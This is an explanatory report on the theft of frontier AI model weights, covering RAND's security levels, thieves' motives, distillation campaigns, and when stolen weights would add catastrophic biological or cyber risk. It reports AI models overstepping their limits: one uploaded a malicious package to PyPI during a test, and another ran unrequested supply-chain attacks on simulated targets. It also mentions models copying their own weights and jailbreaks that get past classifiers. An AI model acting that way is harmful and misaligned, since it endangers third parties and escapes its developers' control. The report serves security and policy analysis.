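# Theft of frontier AI model weights: when it would be catastrophic, and how much the timing of security matters

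## What are model weights, and what counts as stealing them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode an artificial intelligence (AI) model's capabilities. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend very large sums to produce weights, keep those of their best models secret, and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone who copies the weights without permission can use the model for any purpose, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. The worry is greatest for *frontier models*, which are at least as capable as the best existing models when they are made.

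Criminals, terrorists and foreign states would all gain something from stolen weights, but it is not obvious which models, in whose hands, would cause a catastrophe rather than just a commercial loss. It is also unclear how early a developer needs strong protection. The strongest security costs money and slows research, so a company has a reason to delay it until its models are dangerous enough to warrant it, but security added later cannot undo an earlier theft.

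### From training to a file on a disk

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. For example, a unit with three inputs computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b). The w's and b stay the same while the x's change with every request. "The weights" usually refers to all the w's and b's in the network.

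Training sets these numbers, which start out random. The network guesses, typically at the next word in a passage of text. An algorithm then measures the error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and shifts them all slightly. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, also only by changing these numbers.

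Running a finished model, which is called inference, does not change its weights. Software turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the model's layers and gets a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a model costs far less than training one, and a thief who steals the weights pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies most of the subject's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output.

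On disk, the weights are one or more large files. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and RAND reported an estimate in the terabytes for GPT-4. That size makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice, though the weights would still fit on a few ordinary hard drives. In his talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the strongest grade of protection, said that the weights were mainly in data centres but that some researchers still had them on their laptops. A developer cannot simply keep the file offline, because a model earns money only while it runs on machines that answer requests from the internet all day. Besides this public service, RAND counted four other settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, and installations on another organisation's premises.

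Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The original stays in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft. The copy can run without contacting the developer, and the filters that screen requests, the logs and the power to suspend an account all stay on the developer's servers. The copy does keep the refusals trained into the model, but these are part of the weights, so further training can remove them, as Thiergart pointed out. Police might recover one copy and still have no way to show that there was not a second. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Its references point to a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

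### What theft is not

Stealing model weights means obtaining a usable copy without the developer's permission to take it. An engineer who hands the weights to a competitor has stolen them, even if her job gave her access to them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to stolen know-how.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's supervision, as a thief could with stolen weights. ORF Middle East gives an example from the aftermath of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team needed to analyze more than 17,000 log entries full of working attack code, but the commercial models it tried refused. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, which the Beijing laboratory Z.ai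 offers for download, on its own machines and completed the analysis. Apart from the developer's consent, release and theft differ in who gets the model. A release makes it available to everyone, including defenders, while a theft may give it to only one hostile group. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it has no further value.

*Distillation* is the training of one model on another's outputs. The distiller sends questions to the original model and trains a separate model to answer in the same way, which copies part of the original's ability without its weights. Just Security describes disclosures from February 2026 that documented distillation on an industrial scale. Usage varies on whether this counts as stealing weights. RAND includes it because its scope covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. RAND also includes model extraction,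 the attempt to reconstruct a model's weights from its behaviour. Extraction would be theft in the full sense if it recovered a frontier model, but most of the experts RAND consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

*Algorithmic insights*, the methods and know-how that go into building a model, are different from weights. Weights are a single large object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the best insights could be shared in a casual conversation at a party. A thief with stolen weights can use that particular model immediately, but stolen insights only help a thief who has the means to build models. The two overlap somewhat, since a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it.

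Stealing a customer's password or access key is less serious than stealing the weights, because the thief can use the model but doesn't get a copy of it. Every request still goes through the developer's servers, where filters apply and staff can close the account. RAND's framework excludes misuse of a developer's legitimate interfaces.

A model might also copy its own weights to outside machines. The weights would then be outside the developer's control, as they would after a theft, but no human would have stolen them. Thiergart treats this as a loss of control, separate from theft, and argues that developers should regard capable models as a new type of insider threat. Some of the same security measures protect against both dangers, but this report is about human thieves, whose purposes we can reason about from the record of crime and espionage.

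### RAND's two scales

To say how secure a company is, one has to say against whom. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and with their help defined five classes of attack by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match them one for one. (RAND now also writes WSL1 to WSL5 for weights, since its 2026 work on insights introduced a parallel set of levels.)

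| Class | Rough scale of one operation | Plain example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of targets | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy victim | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | A well-known criminal gang; a disgruntled researcher | SL3 |
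| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state support | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power wants most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, not the groups that run them. A criminal group that attacks targets at random is running an OC2 operation, but if it picks one company and works on it for months, that operation is OC3. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. So whether a given state could steal a given model depends on how badly the state wants it.

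Insiders have little money and often no skill at breaking in. RAND still groups them with criminal gangs in OC3 because it judged that a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against organised crime, even though the measures only partly overlap.

RAND also catalogued 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. An attacker may need only one of these routes, so spending more on software defences does not make up for an unguarded door or a bribable employee. Eight of the routes are probably feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers but not for OC1 to OC3. A company that has prepared only for criminals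 may have no defence against those eight.

### What a security level claims

Each security level describes the attacks a system should be able to defeat. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 operations, and one at SL4 will probably defeat most OC4 operations. The claim for SL5 is weaker still, that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most OC5 operations. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. For each level, it also set a benchmark listing the minimum measures it estimated were needed. The lists are cumulative. SL2 requires keeping weights off laptops, SL3 lets staff access them only through software that hampers copying, SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 disconnects all weights not in production use from every outside network. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

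A developer can aim for one of RAND's security levels without adopting the measures RAND lists for it. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety plans, Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such framework, in which the developer adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. That is a legitimate reading, because RAND never meant the benchmarks as a compliance standard. But it means that "SL3" in a company's policy can be the company's own opinion of its defences, which an outsider cannot check against RAND's list.

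A system that meets its security level can still be breached. SL3 gives no assurance against an OC4 operation, and even against OC3 operations it only makes theft unlikely. RAND based the levels on experts' ratings of how feasible each route is for a *single* operation, and warned that where many attempts are likely, the chance that one succeeds is higher. Suppose a system defeats 95 per cent of the operations in some class. Against twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders both learn from failures, but a state that can run a hundred operations a year can keep trying.

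The ratings deserve less trust at the higher security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence cannot settle this because the most advanced attacks seldom become public. RAND thought its assessments might understate the threat for the same reason.

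### Four quantities

RAND's scales leave open which level a particular model needs, and by when. The answer turns on four quantities.

- *Added harm* is the harm that follows from a theft beyond what would have happened without it.
- The *exposure period* is the time from when a model's weights first exist until stealing them would no longer add harm.
- The *theft rate* is the chance per month that a given attacker obtains the weights under the protection then in force.
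- *Build time* is the time between deciding on a security level and having it in force.

At a constant rate of 1 per cent a month, the chance of a theft within a year is about 11 per cent. When a company chooses a stronger security level, the old rate continues to apply until the build time has passed. If the build time is eighteen months and a model's exposure period is twelve, then even a choice made on the day the weights first exist comes too late to protect that model and can help only its successors.

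## What does a thief gain, and what else is needed to use it?

A thief's motive determines which models are worth stealing and how much equipment the thief needs afterwards. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the motives he could think of. He says he wrote it hastily, so it is only as credible as its arguments. The most useful of these explain why stealing weights would be a poor way to make money.

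### Why steal a model?

The most plausible motive is misuse. A thief can train the refusals out of a model to get what Banerjee calls a "helpful-only" version, which does whatever its user asks. He mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses. Developers do not offer the public a model like this, but an attacker can also make one by downloading an open-weight model and training the refusals out of it. Theft therefore adds harm only if the stolen model can do something dangerous that the best open-weight model cannot.

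A state might also want a model that its developer has not released yet. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally to make AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way, and Banerjee thinks this would make it much easier to overtake the leader. He sees less value in stealing an unreleased model that does not speed up research, partly because companies would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance. He is unsure, though, and would not be surprised if attackers got many chances, because security is hard. But if states do save their best attempts for a model that matters, the lack of known thefts so far is weak evidence that such a model will be safe.

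Banerjee expects that a thief who tried to profit by selling access to a stolen model over the internet would fail. In his example, Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale. A stolen model that was better value than anything on the market might attract customers for a while, but the original developer could win them back by releasing its own best model. Banerjee allows that corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down.

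This argument assumes that the thief and the developer want the same customers, but some customers cannot buy from the developer. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Chinese laboratories. One proxy ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Proxies like these already meet the demand for access that developers refuse to sell, and they don't need stolen weights. A thief's service would have an advantage only with customers who want answers that the original model refuses to give, and it would have to stay hidden from the police.

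Banerjee suggests another state might pay more than $100 million for a copy of the weights, but he doubts they are worth that much. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer could not make money by selling access either and would learn little from the weights about building models. He assumes the only buyers would be countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. That seems too narrow, since a country outside the race might want a hacking or surveillance tool that no developer can monitor. The price would probably fall with each sale, because every buyer could resell the weights.

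Selling the weights could still make a criminal gang rich, though the money would hardly interest a state. On RAND's scale, a gang's operation (OC3) costs up to $1 million, so a sale at one hundredth of Banerjee's price would cover it. A gang could also demand money from the developer not to publish the weights, a possibility Banerjee does not consider. But Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that less capable groups could carry out the theft, and worries more about states in any case.

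Learning how the developer built a model is a weak motive for stealing its weights. According to Banerjee, the weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected). He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could ask them about the company's methods. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain information about how their developers trained them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do take the risk seriously, and their recommendations include controlling the use of secret methods as training data. Banerjee also points out that an attacker who can get the weights has probably already taken many of the methods.

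Finally, activists who believe that AI should be open to everyone might steal a model to publish it. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this, because admitting to the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. A developer could also prove that a published model was its own, for example by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and then trying the passphrase on the suspected copy. But proof would not undo the release, and any group that could not have stolen the model itself could now get a copy.

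### How much hardware does it take?

To use the weights, a thief needs software that passes text through the model's layers in the right order. This software is fairly easy to set up if the stolen file records the model's structure, and harder if the file contains only a list of numbers. The thief also needs enough computer memory to hold the model. For a large model, this usually means accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models use.

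A model with one trillion parameters (its weights and biases), stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model needs 13 of them (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Accelerators often come in servers of eight, so in practice the thief needs two servers, with 16 accelerators and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The spare 280 gigabytes can hold the intermediate results for the text the model is processing. If each parameter took two bytes, the thief would need four servers. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would let the model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality.

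This is not much equipment. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, two servers cost $48 an hour, which is about $35,000 a month or $420,000 a year.

Automating AI research would take far more, because a laboratory would need thousands of copies of the model running at once. At two servers per copy, every thousand copies would occupy 16,000 accelerators and cost about $420 million a year. The cost could be lower, because one pair of servers can work on many tasks at the same time, or higher, because AI research also needs accelerators for experiments.

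One argument based on numbers like these is that small groups would gain little from stolen weights, because dangerous uses of a model require hundreds of millions of dollars of compute (processing power), and nobody could easily spend that much in secret. The reply is that a group that wants a weapon needs only the instructions for making one. Once it has got them by questioning the model, it no longer needs the model.

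The reply is right about the cost. A group might need ten million tokens of questions and answers, about as much text as 75 novels. At RAND's 2024 rate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost under $50. A small group could not run the model as efficiently as a large company, but even renting two servers for a full month would cost only the $35,000 calculated above. A shortage of chips would therefore not stop the group from getting the recipe, though the recipe might not work or the group might not be able to follow it.

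Mass surveillance is more expensive. A government that used a model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would need to process 100 billion tokens a day. At RAND's rate this would cost up to $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year, which is within a large state's budget but beyond a terrorist group's.

How much compute a thief needs therefore depends on the harm the thief intends. Export controls on chips could prevent some thieves from automating research or monitoring a whole population, but would do almost nothing to stop someone who needs two servers for a month.

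### Distillation

A company that wants a model like Claude can also copy some of Claude's abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on Claude's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it on a large scale. Anthropic said the companies reached Claude through proxy services with thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that when it banned one account, another took its place. The companies sent huge numbers of similar prompts about the skills they wanted to copy, such as coding. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that it could reward its own model for good ones during training.

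Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts across the three campaigns. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so distillers can evidently start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

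A larger campaign followed. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. In it, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but an average of only about 26 per account, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

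Anthropic competes with these companies and has used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, so its account needs some independent support. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, provided some in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same four companies and added StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused all six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that distillation had made developing frontier models significantly faster and cheaper for these companies.

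The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The error does not undermine the overall accusation, which matches what Anthropic saw on its own servers, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

A distilled model is not as good as a stolen one. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said in an April 2026 memo that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Distillers also need the means to train their own model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A terrorist group could not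 train such a model, but it could download one that a distiller had published.

Distillation also gives the developer a chance to respond, because every request goes through its servers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists countermeasures that the agencies recommend, including limiting how much reasoning a suspected distiller sees, varying the style of answers, and quietly switching the account to a weaker model. The developer's filters can also keep the most dangerous answers out of the distiller's training data. They will not catch everything, though. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) reports that the White House memo describes distillers using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Once a distiller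 has trained its own model, the original developer has no control over it, and Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

If the developer keeps a model entirely in-house, outsiders cannot distil it because they have no outputs to collect. For a model sold to the public, however, distillation reduces the added harm from theft. If a state's laboratories can use distillation to get within six months of a frontier model, stealing the weights gains them at most six months. Even perfect protection of the weights would then preserve only that six-month lead.

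### Stolen insights

A thief who can train models might prefer the developer's methods to its weights. Stolen weights are only one model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that an algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would still have needed to train their own language models, but could have made all of them much more useful.

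Stolen methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of eight in two years, so a state that was two years behind in its methods and stole all the missing ones could train an equally good model with one eighth of the chips it would otherwise need. It would still need the data and engineers to put the methods into practice.

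Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 routes by which an attacker could get insights, six more than RAND found for weights. Most of the new routes exist because people can see, hear and remember an idea. A spy might read a researcher's screen over her shoulder, or a former employee might describe a method to a new employer. The experts thought that even OC1 attackers, the amateurs at the bottom of RAND's scale, could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

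The paper also defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures for securing weights at the corresponding level and adds others.

| Level | What it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | A few basic measures, such as software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments for different secrets, and a programme to detect insiders who might leak them |
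| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, so that a planted employee can reach only one, and strict rules on travel |
| ISL5 | Physically isolated facilities, no remote work on insights, and living quarters on site |

The higher levels would change how researchers work far more than weight security does, because researchers need to discuss their ideas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against states but had major drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed those drawbacks.

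A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. The paper's example is SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. This could be a sensible choice against a gang or a terrorist group, which could not afford to train a frontier model even with the insights. The main exception is a cheap technique for improving a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model. But if a state with its own laboratories and chips can easily steal the insights, strong protection for the weights delays it only for as long as it takes to train a similar model.

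## When would stolen weights help someone cause mass casualties?

Stolen weights help someone kill large numbers of people only if four conditions all hold.

- *Ability:* the model helps with something deadly that the attacker could not manage with textbooks, the internet or the best open-weight model.
- *Safeguards:* the developer's refusals, filters and monitoring were what kept that help from the attacker.
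- *Intent:* the attacker wants to cause mass deaths.
- *Practical steps:* the attacker can do everything the model cannot do, such as getting materials, working in a laboratory and releasing the weapon.

Stealing a model's weights removes only its safeguards. The theft doesn't make the model more capable, and the thief still has to want to kill many people and do the physical work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 per cent chance of building a working weapon without AI and a 5 per cent chance with a frontier model that has no safeguards. If it has a 20 per cent chance of getting round the safeguards on the model the developer sells, its chance of building the weapon without a theft is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8 per cent. Stealing the weights would raise that to 5 per cent, an increase of 3.2 percentage points. But if the group already had a 4 per cent chance using an open-weight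 model, its chance without a theft would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 5% = 4.2 per cent, and the theft would add only 0.8 points.

### How much do the safeguards hold back?

A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can at most make this retraining laborious.

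One way to do so is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and one on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which it did not work. Anthropic removed some material of this kind when it trained Claude Opus 4.6, but concedes in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that a sophisticated thief could plausibly put the knowledge back with further training. A state laboratory could find the missing material and the people to do this training more easily than a terrorist group could.

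The safeguards on a model that hasn't been stolen are imperfect too. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. In February it knew of no public "universal" jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on almost any question in a dangerous field. Hackers it paid to look for such jailbreaks had found some privately, though most seemed to make the model's answers worse.

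According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, a period when about 50,000 people had access. In a separate incident, contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could read the logs afterwards and concluded that the risk was low, but it would have no logs from a stolen copy.

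A stolen copy is also more dependable than a jailbreak. Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way. The developer may find and block a jailbreak during that time, but a stolen copy would keep working. Anthropic says it is unsure about this, because a group might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks one conversation could help a lot if the group is stuck on only one step (*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, 2026). If he is right, models are more dangerous than Anthropic assumes, but theft adds less to the danger, because a brief jailbreak would help nearly as much.

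### Known biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic worries most about germs that could start a pandemic. Nuclear and radiological weapons require materials that are hard to get, whereas lack of knowledge is more of an obstacle to making biological weapons. A contagious disease also spreads on its own, while a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches. A chemical catastrophe would therefore probably take many separate attacks, and the police would have a chance to intervene after the first few.

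Anthropic has two thresholds for help with these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table gives their wording from February 2026 and the security Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets significant help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | For example, teams with experts and moderate resources |
| Possible damage | Catastrophic | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
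| Protection for the weights | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Anthropic has not shown that its models can enable a novice to make a weapon. It adopted stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule this out. In one test, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. That is about 2.5 times as high, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

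A written plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon. The best evidence on the laboratory work comes from the largest public randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few people, the difference means very little.

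The researchers also estimated how much AI helped with a typical single task. Their best estimate was that it made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. If a project needed five such tasks to succeed, and each succeeded or failed independently, an uplift of 1.4 per task would make overall success more than five times as likely. At 0.74, the chance of overall success would fall to about a fifth of what it would be without AI.

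The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let most novices do this work. But it was probably too small to detect even a doubling in the share of people who finished, and an effect of that size would still matter. It is also weak evidence about the models worth stealing in late 2026, which are more than a year newer. A real group could take longer than the participants did, try again after failures or recruit a trained biologist, but it would have to find its own equipment and materials and keep the project secret.

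Before the trial's results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could guide motivated users to biological weapons. Their argument bears mainly on ability, and a novice may still be unable to follow a model's correct guidance. Experts disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice rather than by reading. The trial suggests that tacit knowledge mattered a good deal in 2025, at least for beginners.

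Some people are evidently asking AI models for help with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that one user asked for help making a virus more harmful. We cannot tell from such a request whether the user intended to release anything. Terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons, and their attacks with them have killed relatively few people.

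The people who most want mass deaths are unlikely to be able to steal a frontier model. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers, but not necessarily sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The worst case would be a murderous employee with access to the weights, but this would be very rare. A state that could steal the weights would gain little from CB-1 help, because it can already employ experts on known weapons. So for CB-1, the main danger from theft is that the weights spread from the thief to someone else.

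### Novel weapons

Novel weapons are different because even a state's experts may not know how to make them. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help much with these. It had asked PhD biologists to use a model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger.

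In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and a thief would have it without safeguards.

That sounds close to the table's definition of CB-2, but Anthropic had changed the definition by then. ConductAtlas, in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, records that the model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mowshowitz seems right to call it a narrowing, since a model can speed up a team's work considerably without replacing its best scientist. A model below CB-2 may therefore still be valuable to a weapons programme that steals it.

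The tests are also slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's judgement of that model relied mostly on work by human experts, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Expert trials take time to organise, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

In its August 2026 risk report, described by Mowshowitz, Anthropic roughly estimated the odds of a catastrophe from novel weapons. It gave each possible attacker a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker. The report's overall estimates are 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50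 per decade, which is what these figures imply for ten attackers.

A theft would mainly change the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it doubled that chance for one of the ten attackers, the highest estimate would rise from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent per decade. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. If an attack did that much damage, even this small increase would add about $32 billion to the expected loss per decade.

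Mowshowitz thinks several of the odds are too low. Anthropic accepts that there is credible evidence of secret weapons programmes, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of 10 per cent or less that any given actor makes an attempt. He also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Both objections make theft by a state with such a programme look worse than it does in the calculation.

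### Cyberattack

In a cyberattack, the model can carry out many of the practical steps itself, because the work happens on computers. Removing the safeguards therefore brings an attacker much closer to success than it would with a biological weapon.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) reserves this level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

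The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations install) against simulated targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the figures reflect what the models tend to do as well as what they can do. A thief who asked for them might succeed more often, although real defenders might stop some attacks that worked in the simulation.

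Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a test connected to the real internet, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, may be even better at this kind of work, because in September Anthropic rated it and its sister model, Fable 5.1, as its strongest releases at cyber tasks.

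The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who try to trick the model. An attacker with a stolen copy that no longer refused could ask it for attacks and try them on thousands of targets, as far as their hardware allowed. OpenAI would have no record linking the attempts and could not warn the victims. The attacker could also train the copy on the attacks that worked.

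Even so, breaking into computers seldom kills many people. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would have to disable services that keep people alive, such as hospitals, water treatment and electricity, in many places at once and for long enough that staff could not cope by hand. A Critical rating measures how well a model can break in and does not directly measure how many people would die. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main catastrophic risks in its reports. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

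The risk of mass casualties also depends on what the thief wants. Criminal gangs usually want money, and mass deaths would draw far more government attention than they want. A state at peace has similar reasons for restraint, but these may disappear in a war. The state could then use a model it stole for espionage to help attack an enemy's power stations. The leading cyber powers already have people who can do this, so a stolen model would mostly let them attack more targets at once. It would make a bigger difference to a state with few skilled hackers, but such a state is less able to steal the weights.

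### From one thief to many

If a state steals a model and keeps it on guarded machines, only people the state trusts can use it, but if the weights end up on the open internet, anyone can. Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause mass deaths and could do so with the model's help. A state team of 500 people would almost certainly not include such a person, but a billion people with internet access would include about a hundred.

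Anthropic's *Risk Report* judges this danger unlikely, because someone would have to steal the weights and then make an unguarded version widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

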